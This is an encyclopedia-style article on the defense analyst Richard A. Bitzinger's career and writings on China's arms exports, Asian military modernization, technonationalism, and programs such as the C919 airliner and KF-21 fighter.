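# Richard A. Bitzinger: the career and writings of a defense-industry analyst

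## Education and work in the United States, to 2006

Richard A. Bitzinger was an American analyst of arms industries and Asian militaries. He was a senior fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore from 2006 to 2021 and headed its Military Transformations Program, a research group on military change and technology, from 2012 to 2018. Those dates come from *Richard Bitzinger*, a profile by the Indian research group ORCA. He died in 2023.

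A defense-industry analyst studies who makes weapons, what they cost, whose technology they use, and who buys them. The firms, laboratories and state factories that design and make a country's weapons are called its defense-industrial base. In an article that appears on the Jamestown Foundation's *Richard A. Bitzinger* page, Bitzinger wrote that China's had around 1,000 enterprises and some three million workers.

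The Type-69 tank shows how the four questions are connected. Chinese factories made it to a design that went back to the Soviet T-54, and Thailand bought it for $300,000 apiece, about one-fifth of the estimated cost of a comparable Soviet model. In *Chinese Arms Production and Sales to the Third World* (1991), Bitzinger gave a political explanation for the price: China otherwise sold for cash, but it offered Thailand "friendship" terms because the two countries had a common adversary in Vietnam.

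### Training and posts

Bitzinger took a master's degree at the Monterey Institute in California, then did further postgraduate study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Richard A. Bitzinger*, a profile from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and Policy Forum's *Richard A Bitzinger* describe this in almost the same words, and neither gives a year or a subject. No profile credits him with a doctorate, though one RSIS page calls him "Dr". He may have started a doctorate at UCLA and not finished it, but that is a guess.

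The order of Bitzinger's first jobs is uncertain. *Books By Richard A. Bitzinger*, a page on the bookseller LoveReading's site, lists the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where he was an intelligence analyst, before RAND, but the list may not be chronological. ORCA also mentions the CIA, while the Lowy Institute and Policy Forum mention only work for the US government. None of these sources gives dates for his government work.

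Bitzinger published on the arms trade in 1991 at RAND, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that does much of its work under contract to the Pentagon. An early profile by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia puts RAND before his next known employer, the Defense Budget Project, a nonprofit center in Washington that studied how defense spending affects national security policy. FPRI also mentions an unspecified job at UCLA. The Project later became the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). Three profiles list him at CSBA, all with "Affairs" in place of "Assessments", and two list him at the Project, but none lists both. He may have stayed through the name change, or later writers may have used his old employer's new name.

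In 1999–2000 he was a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank focused on US-European relations. He then became an associate professor at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies (APCSS) in Honolulu, a Defense Department school for officers and officials from the region. It is unclear when he arrived, but APCSS lists three papers by him from 2004: one in March on the Asia-Pacific arms market, one in April on Taiwan's difficulty buying arms, and one in October on the obstacles to transforming the region's militaries. The profiles don't link any of his publications to the CIA, CSBA or the Atlantic Council.

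### China as an arms dealer

The Gulf War of 1991 made the arms trade an urgent matter in Washington. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Global Arms Trade* (1991), a report for Congress, that Iraq had obtained a vast modern arsenal from the Soviet Union, Western Europe, China and others despite having little or no defense industry of its own. That year Bitzinger wrote his RAND study for the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, as part of a project on what newer Third World arms exporters meant for American forces and interests. China was by far the largest of these exporters.

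He divided the history of China's arms exports at 1977. Before then China exported few weapons, often at very low prices or for free. They went to revolutionary movements such as the Khmer Rouge, friendly African states such as Tanzania, and governments at odds with Moscow. Mao Zedong scorned the superpowers as "merchants of death". Under Deng Xiaoping the motive became financial. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, needed modern equipment but had a shrinking budget, and arms exports could bring in hard currency and foreign technology. Much of what China sold came directly from the PLA's surplus.

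From 1982 to 1989 China delivered over $13 billion worth of arms to the Third World, which made it the fifth-largest supplier, just behind Britain at $14 billion and far behind the Soviet Union at $133 billion. Between the first half of that period and the second, deliveries rose by 37 percent and new agreements by more than 137 percent. The trade depended heavily on the Iran-Iraq War, which lasted most of the decade. Iraq took $4.2 billion of the total and Iran $3.3 billion, together 57 percent. Some of these arms were delivered indirectly. Fighters reached Iran through North Korea, and Egypt and Jordan assembled Chinese aircraft kits and passed the planes on to Iraq, so that Beijing could deny having delivered them.

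Bitzinger did not think the United States had much to fear from most of these weapons, which he said had "a nuisance value" at best. Most were copies of Soviet designs from the 1950s and early 1960s. He judged that American countermeasures should defeat the missiles, that Chinese antitank weapons probably could not penetrate American armor, and that Chinese equipment had performed unremarkably for Iraq in the Gulf War. It had also upset few regional balances, because the buyers' likely opponents were usually better armed, as India was compared with Pakistan, and Israel compared with Egypt.

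He made exceptions that matter more than the rule. The Silkworm, an anti-ship missile, posed little danger to warships but alarmed commercial shippers in the Gulf. In his introduction he writes that China sold it to Iraq, but in his detailed account the buyer is Iran. In 1988 China transferred between 12 and 60 intermediate-range ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia, which cooled relations between Riyadh and Washington for a time. China was also discussing shorter-range missiles with Syria. The low prices were themselves a threat, because a poor country could buy enough Chinese equipment to overwhelm a better-armed opponent.

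He saw three courses open to Beijing. It could pursue many small deals with new customers, modernize everything it made, or specialize. He called the second nearly impossible without massive foreign help and thought the third the most promising. Dozens of air forces would soon have to replace old MiGs, Mirages and F-5s, and neither the Soviet Union nor the West was developing a simple, cheap fighter. Even the American F-16 had become too heavy and expensive for much of the Third World. China could fill that gap with its Super-7 project and also sell antiship and ballistic missiles, becoming a supplier of what he called "mid-tech" weapons.

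Bitzinger was right about the direction of China's arms exports. The Super-7 led to a cheap export fighter, the JF-17, which China developed with Pakistan. But he underestimated their scale, which grew well beyond a niche. Raska and Bitzinger (2020), writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, described a China that since 2010 had sped up its change from large importer to net exporter and was bidding for contracts in missiles, armored vehicles, artillery, ships, air defense and drones. The broad modernization he had thought nearly impossible did happen, though it took about twenty years. At least one deal in the RAND study, a 1990 agreement to sell Pakistan a nuclear-powered submarine, never went through.

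Bitzinger brought the subject to academic readers in *Arms to Go* (1992), an article in *International Security* on Chinese arms sales to the Third World. Later specialists knew him for this work. Medeiros and Gill (2000) thank him in *Chinese Arms Exports*, a study of the policy and organizations behind the trade.

### Weapons without a single nationality

Some of the weapons in the RAND study combined work from several countries. The F-7M Airguard fighter was based on the Soviet MiG-21, built in China and fitted with better electronics from GEC Avionics of Britain. Its buyers included Pakistan, Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Iran. Bitzinger's second article in *International Security*, *The Globalization of the Arms Industry* (1994), is about this spread of weapons development and manufacture across borders through licensing, joint ventures, shared programs and foreign ownership.

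In *The globalization of the arms industry* he argued that the traditional pattern of each country developing and building its own weapons was giving way to international development, production and marketing. Wholly national production might be declining, and multinational production seemed to be growing, partly through collaboration on particular weapons and increasingly through links between firms. In the subtitle he called this "the next proliferation challenge", where proliferation means the spread of weapons and of the means to make them.

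Licensing is the clearest example of how shared production can lead to proliferation. A country that buys a license to build a tank, rather than a finished tank, also gets drawings, tools and trained workers, which it keeps when the contract ends. It can then repair and alter the tank without the supplier's help. It may eventually sell its own version to third countries, and the original supplier has little control over those sales.

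Bitzinger's material on China already included cases in which buyers acquired know-how as well as weapons. Pakistan had a license to produce the Type-69 tank. North Korea bought an antiaircraft missile and its technology so that it could maintain its own stocks. China was helping Egypt upgrade its missile plants and improve its version of a Soviet shoulder-fired missile, and Egypt exported many of its missile systems to other Arab and African states. China could also gain know-how from its buyers. Egypt and Iraq supposedly traded one or two Soviet MiG-23s, more advanced than anything China had, for Chinese aircraft, and the Chinese reportedly tried to copy the MiGs.

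Commercial pressure keeps the process going, and a commentary on the arms trade (RSIS, 2006) gives figures for that pressure. Military exports made up about a third of the Swedish firm Saab's revenues, and Israel's defense industry exported about three-quarters of its output. Even in the United States, with its huge home market, the production lines for the F-15, the F-16 and the M-1 tank ran only for foreign customers. Sellers that depend on exports will offer technology to win orders, often through "offsets", side benefits such as local manufacture that come with the contract. Germany, for example, transferred submarine production technology to South Korea.

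A license to build a weapon does not, however, give the buyer the ability to design one. This limit is central to Bitzinger's *Towards a brave new arms industry?* (2003), a book of about 100 pages for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. It covers "second-tier" arms producers, meaning the smaller industrialized countries and the main producers of the developing world. These states had tried to end their dependence on foreign suppliers by making their own weapons. Most had failed because their research and manufacturing were too weak to do without foreign technology. After the Cold War most of them had to cut their arms industries sharply, and Bitzinger followed the adjustment through five case studies. He concluded that they were giving up on self-sufficiency and accepting a subordinate place in a worldwide industry.

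He thought that industry might take a hub-and-spoke form. A few large firms at the center would keep design, development and systems integration, which means making the engine, radar, weapons and software work together. Second-tier countries would make specialized systems or simple parts to order. They would gain economically and technically but lose the independence they had built their factories to achieve.

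The 1994 article and the 2003 book are somewhat in tension. If the spokes make mainly components, the most valuable knowledge stays at the hub and what spreads is mostly manufacturing skill, which is a smaller danger than "the next proliferation challenge" suggests. More recent evidence leans toward the earlier warning. RSIS's *Emerging Suppliers* (2025) says that industrial integration across borders has supported new arms suppliers, which are no longer just spokes, and helped advanced weapons spread. It predicts that rivalry between states will moderate this shift but not reverse it. The commentary comes from Bitzinger's former school, so it is not fully independent.

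### Modernization and transformation

At APCSS, Bitzinger turned to the armed forces that buy the weapons. The debate at the time was about the revolution in military affairs (RMA), in which new technology, doctrine and organization together greatly change how wars are fought. The United States led the RMA. Loo (2005), in *U.S. Military Transformation and Implications for Asian Security*, traced the first hints of it to the Gulf War of 1991 and found a more concrete picture in the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Force transformation is the attempt to remake armed forces around such a change. An air force that replaces old fighters with new ones has modernized, but to transform itself it would also have to change how it commands, trains and fights, and how it works with the army and navy.

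In *Come the Revolution*, an article for the *Naval War College Review*, Bitzinger (2005) acknowledged that Asia-Pacific militaries had made "impressive strides in modernization" but said that this did not amount to transformation. He described transformation as "the promise of a paradigm shift in the character and conduct of warfare", a passage that the Malaysian analyst Stephen Leong quoted at a Tokyo conference the following year. By that high standard, even a long list of expensive purchases is little evidence of transformation.

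Others had been more willing to see the revolution taking place in Asia. According to the summary of a 2001 APCSS conference, governments were buying arms more selectively than before, for fixed war scenarios, and RMA ideas were guiding the buildup more than they had guided the previous one. The summary also attributed "an invisible arms competition" to interest in the RMA. Bitzinger's distinction is a fair reply to this, because a government can choose its weapons with the RMA in mind and still leave its doctrine and chain of command unchanged.

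Leong (2006), in *Implications of Those Transformations for Southeast Asia*, described obstacles that support Bitzinger's doubt. Except in Singapore, high costs and a shortage of skilled people and technology pushed Southeast Asian forces toward gradual change. Their governments put economic and social development first and did not see one another as threats. Until 1990, Malaysia had focused on fighting a communist insurgency at home, a land war that required little advanced equipment.

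Countries in the region responded differently, though. In *East Asia's military transformation*, Tan found that South Korea, Australia and Singapore were the most enthusiastic, while politics held back Japan and Taiwan. America's main allies felt they had to respond in some way, because their forces had to be able to operate with American ones.

*Come the Revolution* also asked whether Asian militaries needed the revolution at all, and what would happen if they went without it. Leong thought the American model was too exotic for fighting terrorism and insurgency, the threats Malaysia knew best and was confident of handling. But he also expected the digital gap to widen until friendly states would struggle to contribute anything useful to a joint operation with the United States.

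## Singapore from 2006: research post, regional militaries and press commentary

In 2006, a year after *Come the Revolution*, Bitzinger left Honolulu for Singapore to join the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS). On 1 January 2007, IDSS became part of a larger school, RSIS, which is an autonomous institute within Nanyang Technological University.

### The school and the program

Tony Tan, Singapore's defense minister, founded IDSS in 1996 to give his ministry a second source of geopolitical analysis. Its first director, S. R. Nathan, had led the ministry's intelligence division. RSIS's *IDSS At 25* (2021) describes a think tank meant to ask "inconvenient" questions and a graduate school meant to train scholars and officials. The school also runs an intensive week of talks for senior military officers from the region and beyond. So Bitzinger was writing partly for the Singapore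 government and partly for students and foreign officers.

The Military Transformations Program dates from 2003 and studies how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. According to RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*, it now concentrates on new kinds of weapons, competition between militaries, and the rules that govern new technology. It has a staff of four, holds an annual conference, and regularly publishes papers and newspaper articles.

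ORCA lists Bitzinger as a senior fellow until 2021 and an adjunct senior fellow after that. But the bookseller Abbey's biography for a book he co-edited in 2019 describes him as "presently a Visiting Senior Fellow". Most likely, he moved to a visiting post when he gave up the program in 2018, and ORCA counts both posts as one. Raska signed *Singapore’s Approach to Military Modernization* (2019) as the program's coordinator, which fits a handover at about that time. Bitzinger kept working with the group, and in January 2023 he co-wrote its workshop report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine.

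### Beyond "mere" modernization

In 2005 Bitzinger had contrasted modernization with transformation, but in Singapore he described something in between. In *Military Modernization in the Asia-Pacific*, written in 2008, Bitzinger (2009) argued that many of the region's militaries had gone past "mere" modernization because they were acquiring abilities they had never had: force projection (the ability to fight far from home), attack from beyond the enemy's reach, stealth, and networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

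The distinction matters to a country's neighbors because a new fighter that replaces an old one may change little for them, while a tanker aircraft that refuels it in the air brings new targets within range. Bitzinger counted six countries that had tankers or would soon get them: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. China had acquired 12 submarines from Russia and built up to 16 diesel-electric ones of its own since 2000. Singapore had acquired six second-hand submarines from Sweden, and Malaysia, which had never operated any, was buying two.

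His list is less tidy than his argument, because it includes destroyers and fighters that replaced older ones and mixes deliveries with plans. Indonesia never bought the six Russian submarines he expected it to get. He reported a Chinese aircraft carrier only as a rumor for 2015–2020, but the first one entered service in 2012. He also noted that Japan's new "helicopter destroyers" looked like small carriers and might one day take jets. Japan has since begun adapting two larger ships of this kind for the F-35.

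He still did not think the region had transformed its forces, though it had "the kernel" of what transformation required, mostly hardware. He was more doubtful in a 2011 talk at the University of California, San Diego. Marvin reported in *Expanding East Asian Militaries* that Bitzinger questioned whether the region was buying enough advanced weapons to make a practical difference, and said its militaries preferred new hardware to better training and doctrine.

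In the interview that followed, that caution led him to underestimate China's J-20 stealth fighter, which he took for a technology demonstrator. He thought China might build "a handful", but it has built several hundred. He was more accurate about Russia's T-50, predicting that its development would be long and painful.

In December 2006 he had written a paper for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on what US military transformation implied for the region. The 2009 paper partly answers Leong's worry that friendly forces would fall too far behind American ones to fight alongside them. Australia, Japan and South Korea had imported more than $50 billion of arms in a decade. Some of these systems, such as the Aegis radar and fire-control system, could link their ships directly to the US fleet. Bitzinger assessed the region's new capabilities in a chapter of NBR's *Strategic Asia 2010–11*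 and returned to the build-up in *Military Modernization in Asia* (Bitzinger 2014).

### Money and sellers

In *A new arms race?*, an article about the region's navies, Bitzinger (2009) gave money as one of two reasons the build-up was possible. Between 2000 and 2007, adjusted for inflation, Malaysia's military budget grew from $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion and Indonesia's from $2.2 billion to $4.2 billion. Singapore's grew by a third, to $6.1 billion. Spending in India, South Korea and Australia rose by 35 to 42 percent, while Japan's and Taiwan's stayed roughly flat.

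China's spending growth stood out. By China's own statistics, its defense budget rose 13.7 percent a year in real terms from 1997 to 2005. Bitzinger added that the budget had more than quintupled in real terms since 1997, which looks too high. Twelve years of growth at 13.7 percent would be a little under a fivefold increase, so growth would have had to speed up after 2005 for his figure to be right.

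The other reason was a buyer's market in arms. The Asia-Pacific imported nearly $67 billion worth of arms from 2000 to 2007, second only to the Middle East. It took 75 percent of Russia's deliveries, about a third of America's, and more than half of what France and Germany agreed to sell. Exporters would sell almost any conventional weapon and add offsets to win the order. Bitzinger thought such "sweetheart deals" could influence what a military bought as much as threats did, and concluded that exporters' competition for market share was increasingly driving the build-up.

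Two years later, when Marvin asked what had changed in the region, his emphasis was different: "In a word, China." Both explanations can be true, since China's rise gave its neighbors a reason to buy and exporters eager for sales gave them the means. But China seems the stronger explanation. The trade figures show how much the sellers needed Asia, but not that Asian governments would have bought much less from choosier suppliers. China was also building many of its own ships and missiles, with little involvement from Western sellers.

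Bitzinger would have liked the exporters to hold back, but he didn't expect them to. He called conventional arms sales a prisoner's dilemma. If one country refuses to sell a weapon, a competitor will usually sell it instead, so no country gains by refusing alone. He thought only an agreement among the main exporters could change that, and he found the prospect "not a very encouraging" one.

### Arms race or arms competition

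Both 2009 titles raise the question of whether this was an arms race, but Bitzinger never quite said it was. Under his strict definition, the countries must already be hostile and plan against each other's capabilities, spending must rise steeply or steadily, and each side must seek superiority, and in general dominance, rather than safety. In an arms competition, by contrast, rivals mainly try to preserve the existing balance. He thought the new weapons could start or worsen arms races where tensions were already high, as between China and Taiwan or India and Pakistan, and lead to expensive competitions elsewhere.

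Even the Taiwan Strait was a doubtful case by this definition. Taiwan's defense budget had been flat for years before rising 15 percent in 2008, and the Taiwanese weapons he listed were defenses against missiles, ships and landings. The two sides were reacting to each other, but only China could have hoped for superiority.

Others in the field disagreed about the term "arms race". RSIS's *Arms Races in Asia?* (2010) found it premature, while the Australian strategist Desmond Ball was readier to use it. His 2010 chapter, cited in Ball (2011), has "An Emerging Complex Arms Race" in its title.

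Bitzinger worried that arms purchases could waste money as well as lead to war. South Korea wanted an ocean-going navy to rival those of Japan and China, which could take money from its defenses against North Korea. Thailand had bought an aircraft carrier of "little strategic value". He also asked whether Western countries should sell modern submarines to Southeast Asia. He did not name Singapore in that discussion, though it had more such submarines than any of its neighbors.

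### Why he thought war unlikely

In *Why East Asian war is unlikely*, published in the journal *Survival*, Bitzinger and Desker (2008) argued that East Asia had many unresolved disputes but was probably more stable than it looked, and that a more assertive China was not necessarily a more aggressive one. Barry Desker, then dean of RSIS, had made a similar case that June in RSIS's *Why War is Unlikely in Asia* (2008), where he called the region a zone of both relative insecurity and relative strategic stability.

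This is mostly consistent with Bitzinger's writing on arms. The *Survival* article is about how likely a war is, while the arms papers are largely about how much faster, longer-ranged and perhaps more devastating it would be. An arms competition that aims to preserve a balance is also compatible with peace. The article and the papers conflict over the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive purchases frighten its neighbors into buying more. Bitzinger believed this was happening in the Taiwan Strait, where tension had grown as both militaries became more capable. If he was right, the stability he and Desker described was weakening, even if slowly.

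The same issue of *Survival* carried an opposing article by the Australian strategist Hugh White, *Why war in Asia remains thinkable* (2008). White argued that peace depended on a new regional order, for which the United States would have to give up primacy, China its hopes of primacy, and Japan its strategic dependence. He did not assume they would make such large sacrifices. No war between the region's major powers has followed, which slightly favors Bitzinger and Desker but doesn't refute White, who said only that such a war was possible.

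### The Chinese military under Xi Jinping

China was central to this work. In 2019 Bitzinger and James Char, a researcher in the RSIS China program, published *Reshaping the Chinese Military*, an edited volume on the PLA's roles and missions under Xi Jinping, who became China's leader in 2012. It examines both what the Party wants the army to do and what the army can do.

In *Modernising China's Military, 1997-2012*, Bitzinger had already assessed the force that Xi took over. He found that the PLA had noticeably improved in missile attack, precision strike, joint operations, and projecting power by sea and air. It was still weak compared with the American armed forces, but he thought comparing it with its likely local opponents, such as Taiwan, was more telling. This judgment is more generous than the one he gave Marvin, when he called much of what China wanted to do with its new weapons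 "still aspirational".

### Press commentary

Bitzinger's short articles often reworked his longer ones. An undated piece on the news site Asia Times opens with almost the same words as his 2009 paper. His most regular outlet seems to have been the school's series, RSIS Commentaries. In a September 2010 commentary, Bitzinger (2010) advised Asian arms makers to work with Western firms even in "a decidedly subordinate role". He wrote at least seven articles for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, but the Lowy Institute lists only one for its site, the *Interpreter*.

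Bitzinger sometimes published versions of the same article in two outlets. In December 2012 he predicted in an article for RSIS that China would struggle to sell passenger jets abroad (Bitzinger 2012). China Brief published a longer version the next month, titled *China and Commercial Aircraft Production*.

### The airliner forecast

Bitzinger began the article's case against China's airliners by withdrawing his April 2010 forecast that the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet, would revitalize Asia's aircraft industry. He called the forecast "at best premature, if not totally wide of the mark". The ARJ21 was at least five years late, and its wing had failed a load test.

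COMAC, the state company that makes the ARJ21, was also developing the C919, a 150- to 200-seat rival to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Bitzinger saw two advantages for China, a huge home market and determined political backing, but he also pointed to the delays and a lack of real customers. Nearly all the orders came from Chinese airlines, probably under government pressure, and reportedly no airline had paid a deposit. The US aviation regulator would not certify the C919 until it had approved the ARJ21. Foreign airlines would have to trust a manufacturer with no track record, and COMAC relied on foreign firms for critical parts, including the C919's engines. Bitzinger concluded that it would be a long time, "if ever", before China threatened Boeing and Airbus, and that its airliners would probably always sell overwhelmingly to Chinese buyers.

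Bitzinger kept to this view. In *China's New Commercial Airliner* (2017), he called the C919's first flight a milestone but still saw "an uphill battle" abroad. In *China's C919 Airliner* (2021), he said that China's aircraft industry had long "overpromised and underdelivered".

The figures since then mostly support him. Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) gives the date of the first delivery, and Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026) has the recent totals. Chen adds in *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target* that COMAC reportedly lowered its 2025 target during the year.

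| C919 | Planned or expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 2014 | 2017 |
| First delivery | 2016 | December 2022 |
| Deliveries in 2025 | 75, later cut to 25 | 16 |
| Deliveries in 2026 | 33 | 12 by early December |

For comparison, Airbus delivered 607 A320-family jets in 2025 (Airbus 2026). The C919 still has no Western certification. Chinese airlines and leasing companies placed all 210 orders that COMAC announced at the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. The C919's few foreign customers are smaller airlines in Southeast Asia.

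Bitzinger was less accurate about the cause. He treated the foreign parts mainly as evidence that the planes were not very Chinese, and he did not foresee that a government might cut off the supply. Gulf Times lists US export controls on the C919's engines among the reasons for the shortfall in 2026. According to CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, Chinese-made parts would make COMAC less vulnerable to US restrictions but could make its planes harder to sell abroad.

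He also underestimated how useful the planes would be in China. Using COMAC's figures, Tu (2026) reported in *Domestically produced C909 plane marks 10-year commercial operations Sunday* that the ARJ21, since renamed the C909, makes up 70 percent of China's regional fleet, with 186 in service. Airlines fly each C919 3.2 times a day on average, against 3.7 for the A320, so they are using the planes, not just buying them to please Beijing.

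*COMAC* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, takes the opposite view to Bitzinger's and calls the company a looming threat to the global industry. Both views could turn out to be right, because Boeing and Airbus expect China to need around 9,000 new jets by 2045, more than any other region, and COMAC could take a great deal of business from them without exporting much. It would first have to build far more planes. *Comac's Homegrown Aircraft Goes Global* (Sher, 2024) reports that it planned to make 150 C919s a year by 2028.

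## Books on Asia's arms industries, 2009–2021

Bitzinger's doubts about the C919 resembled his doubts about Asian weapons. In both cases, a government could pay for a national product without making it competitive. In Singapore he wrote or edited three books about this problem in Asia's arms industries.

The first, *The Modern Defense Industry* (2009), is a 375-page reference work that he edited. The economist J. Paul Dunne describes the industry from the end of the Cold War to the mid-2000s, and other contributors cover export controls, offsets and small arms. Bitzinger wrote the introduction, on the challenges facing arms makers, and an appendix on the main companies. The book also came out in Chinese and Korean.

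Export controls and offsets both affect how much know-how leaves the seller's country. In his later books, Bitzinger examined what the buying country can do with that know-how and whether the result is worth the money.

### Technonationalism

His main book on the subject is *Arming Asia* (2017), which followed an article on the same theme, "Defense Industries in Asia and the Technonationalist Impulse" (2016). He wanted to know whether Asian states could rely on themselves for arms when each generation of weapons is harder to develop than the last.

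Technonationalism is the policy of building technology at home, even at higher cost, because a state sees it as a source of security and status. In a 2017 Asia Times column, Bitzinger credited the word to the American political economist Robert Reich and quoted the political scientist Richard Samuels, who described a "struggle for independence and autonomy through the indigenization of technology".

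The most obvious motive for building weapons at home is fear of an embargo. Taiwan developed its own fighter, the Ching-kuo, in the 1980s because the United States would not sell it the F-16. Governments also hope that arms factories will bring skills and technology to the rest of the economy. Bitzinger thought that designing a fighter also lets a country show that it is a modern and independent power, which buying a cheaper foreign one does not. This helps to explain why governments persist with programs that make little commercial sense.

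Price and quality still matter. When the United States agreed to sell Taiwan the F-16 in 1992, Taiwan cut its planned purchase of Ching-kuo fighters from 250 to 130.

### From kits to original designs

Countries usually work up to designing their own weapons in stages. They first assemble kits of foreign parts, then make more of the parts themselves under license, then modify a foreign design or develop a weapon with a foreign partner.

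South Korea went through all these stages with fighters. In its F-16 program of the 1990s, it bought 12 finished planes, assembled 36 from kits and built 72 under license. It then developed the T-50 trainer with the American firm Lockheed Martin and turned it into a light fighter, the FA-50. Its current fighter, the KF-21, is a new design.

The last step is the hardest, as Bitzinger had argued in his 2003 book. In his 2010 commentary, he said that Asian producers would need to invest heavily in research and systems integration and form closer links with civilian industry.

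Most arms makers in the Asia-Pacific are still at an early stage of development. They produce rifles, ammunition and patrol boats, or assemble helicopters and armored vehicles from imported parts. Bitzinger called them third-tier producers and wrote mainly about the second tier, which he divided into three groups.

Japan was in a group of its own, as an advanced industrial country that made a narrow range of very good weapons. It had long banned their export, so its production runs were short and its prices high. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Indonesia were newer industrial economies with modest but growing arms industries. China and India had broad industries with gaps in research and in the most difficult components. India's Tejas fighter, for example, has an American engine, and its first squadron was formed in 2016, 33 years after the program began. China's J-10 fighter originally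 had a Russian engine.

Bitzinger concluded that self-reliance had given Asian states factories, skills and some useful weapons, but that most of them still depended on imports for the most advanced equipment. China was the possible exception. In an article on Southeast Asia, he called the results in most cases "decidedly disappointing", because few of the region's arms industries could sustain themselves economically or technologically. He did see new interest in arms production in Indonesia and Malaysia, which rising defense budgets helped to support.

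### The KF-21 fighter

The KF-21 is a good test of this argument because Bitzinger himself chose the program, then called the KF-X, as the subject of his 2017 column on technonationalism. It is a supersonic fighter with modern electronics but without full stealth, since the first version carries its weapons externally. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) gives most of the dates below in *25年磨一劍！韓國「紫鷹」正式入列 首架自製量產KF-21交付*. Defense Industry Daily's *KF-X Fighter* reports the 2013 pause.

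| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 | President Kim Dae-jung proposes a Korean fighter |
| 2010 | Indonesia joins and promises 20 percent of the development cost |
| March 2013 | Seoul puts the program on hold for 18 months |
| December 2015 | Full development begins |
| July 2022 | First flight of a prototype |
| July 2026 | Development ends after about 1,600 test flights without a serious accident |
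| September 2026 | The air force receives its first production aircraft |

In 2013 the official estimate of the KF-21's development cost was about $5.5 billion, which Defense Industry Daily thought too low. According to *KF-21* (Δημητράτος, 2026), the final figure was $6 billion, and the first 40 aircraft are due by 2028. That is a small overrun for a fighter, but the increase was larger in won, which fell against the dollar in between.

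The number of planes ordered matters as much as the total development cost. South Korea plans to buy at least 120 KF-21s. If it buys exactly 120, development adds $50 million to the production cost of each plane. If exports doubled the number, that share would fall to $25 million. A country with a medium-sized air force therefore needs foreign customers to make its own fighter affordable.

Indonesia was supposed to provide some of that help, but by 2013 it had paid only about $165 million. It later fell behind on its payments, and in 2024 Seoul agreed to cut Indonesia's share by more than half.

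The foreign content is concentrated in the engine, the American F414, which General Electric designed and a Korean firm builds under license. Lockheed Martin provided technical help. In 2015 the United States refused to transfer four important technologies, including the radar, so South Korea developed its own. Technonationalists hope for something close to this, where a supplier's refusal leads to a new domestic capability.

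Singsit (2026), in *Domestic tech gives Seoul control over KF-21 exports, says GlobalData*, reports that these domestic systems could help exports because Seoul would need fewer approvals from foreign governments. It would still need foreign approval for the engine. In 1978 the United States stopped Sweden from selling its Viggen fighter to India because the plane's engine was of American design.

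The politics fit Bitzinger's description well. 최 (2026) reported in *한국형 전투기 KF-21 개발 완료⋯착수 10년 7개월만* that, at the July 2026 ceremony marking the end of the KF-21's development, the head of South Korea's arms procurement agency promised to prove the country's strength through technological independence and self-reliant defense.

Bitzinger was most doubtful about sales. In a second column for the same site, Bitzinger (2017) wrote that South Korea had "few stable customers it can count on for follow-on orders" and had to fight for every sale. One reader replied that the new fighter, the KF-21, would have little competition because production of the F-16, F-15, Rafale, Typhoon and Super Hornet would end before 2025. That prediction was wrong, and the KF-21 will have to compete with several of those aircraft.

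### Domestic weapons and military strength

The third book, Kurç, Bitzinger and Neuman's *Defence industries in the 21st century* (2021), collects journal articles on arms industries from Brazil to Central Asia. The editors ask why countries that set out to build such industries get such different results. Their main conclusion is that domestic and international factors act together: the world market opens some options and closes others, and domestic politics determines which ones a government takes. This is hard to disagree with but doesn't help much in predicting which country will succeed.

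In his own chapter, Bitzinger asked whether Asia's arms industries had made its armed forces stronger, and found that outside China their weapons added only "partial value". A country may build its own warships but still depend on foreign suppliers for the engines, radars and missiles. If those suppliers stop deliveries, the ships are much less useful.

The chapter by the political scientist Marc DeVore suggests judging a domestic arms industry by whether its value lies in guaranteeing supplies or in helping armed forces adapt. An industry that depends on foreign parts may be poor at guaranteeing supplies but still help forces adapt, because its engineers can alter a weapon within weeks when an enemy finds a way around it. Bitzinger probably undervalues this ability, since his test is about the equipment an armed force has in peacetime. His own work on Israel includes several examples of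 such adaptation.

### Israel and Singapore

In 2021 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Bitzinger's article on innovation in small states. He had already set out its argument in a research brief, *Military-Technological Innovation in Small States* (Bitzinger, 2018). The article belongs to a series on defense innovation in different kinds of country. IGCC (2022), the University of California institute that supported the series, grouped Israel and Singapore as small countries with advanced abilities.

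Both countries have small populations and no room to retreat in a war. They rely on conscripts and reservists, spend heavily on defense, and are more technologically advanced than most of their neighbors. Both set up arms industries to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Because the countries are similar, Bitzinger could ask why they had such different results.

Israel had produced original drones, precision weapons and missile defenses. Its Iron Dome system shoots down short-range rockets, and its Trophy system protects armored vehicles by firing at incoming antitank weapons. Singapore's industry was strongest in small arms, light armored vehicles, shipbuilding and maintenance. Bitzinger found most of its weapons "remarkably prosaic" and described its approach as copying or, at best, "creative adaptation".

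He gave two main explanations. The first was that danger forced Israel to innovate, while Singapore mostly did so by choice. Singapore already had a large lead over its likely opponents, and he did not expect them to catch up soon. The second was social. Israelis were informal and ready to argue with their superiors, and the army improvised through crash programs such as Iron Dome. Singapore was hierarchical and cautious. The state owned its largest firms, and concentrated ownership encouraged managers to choose low-risk projects.

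The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, because Israel and Singapore differ in all of them. In 2018 Bitzinger gave danger and culture similar weight, but in 2021 he attributed Israel's success mostly to danger. That was an improvement, because the cultural argument is the weakest part of the brief. He generalized about a whole population when he wrote that Israelis were "by nature" more willing to take risks. The point about ownership is more specific and easier to check against other countries.

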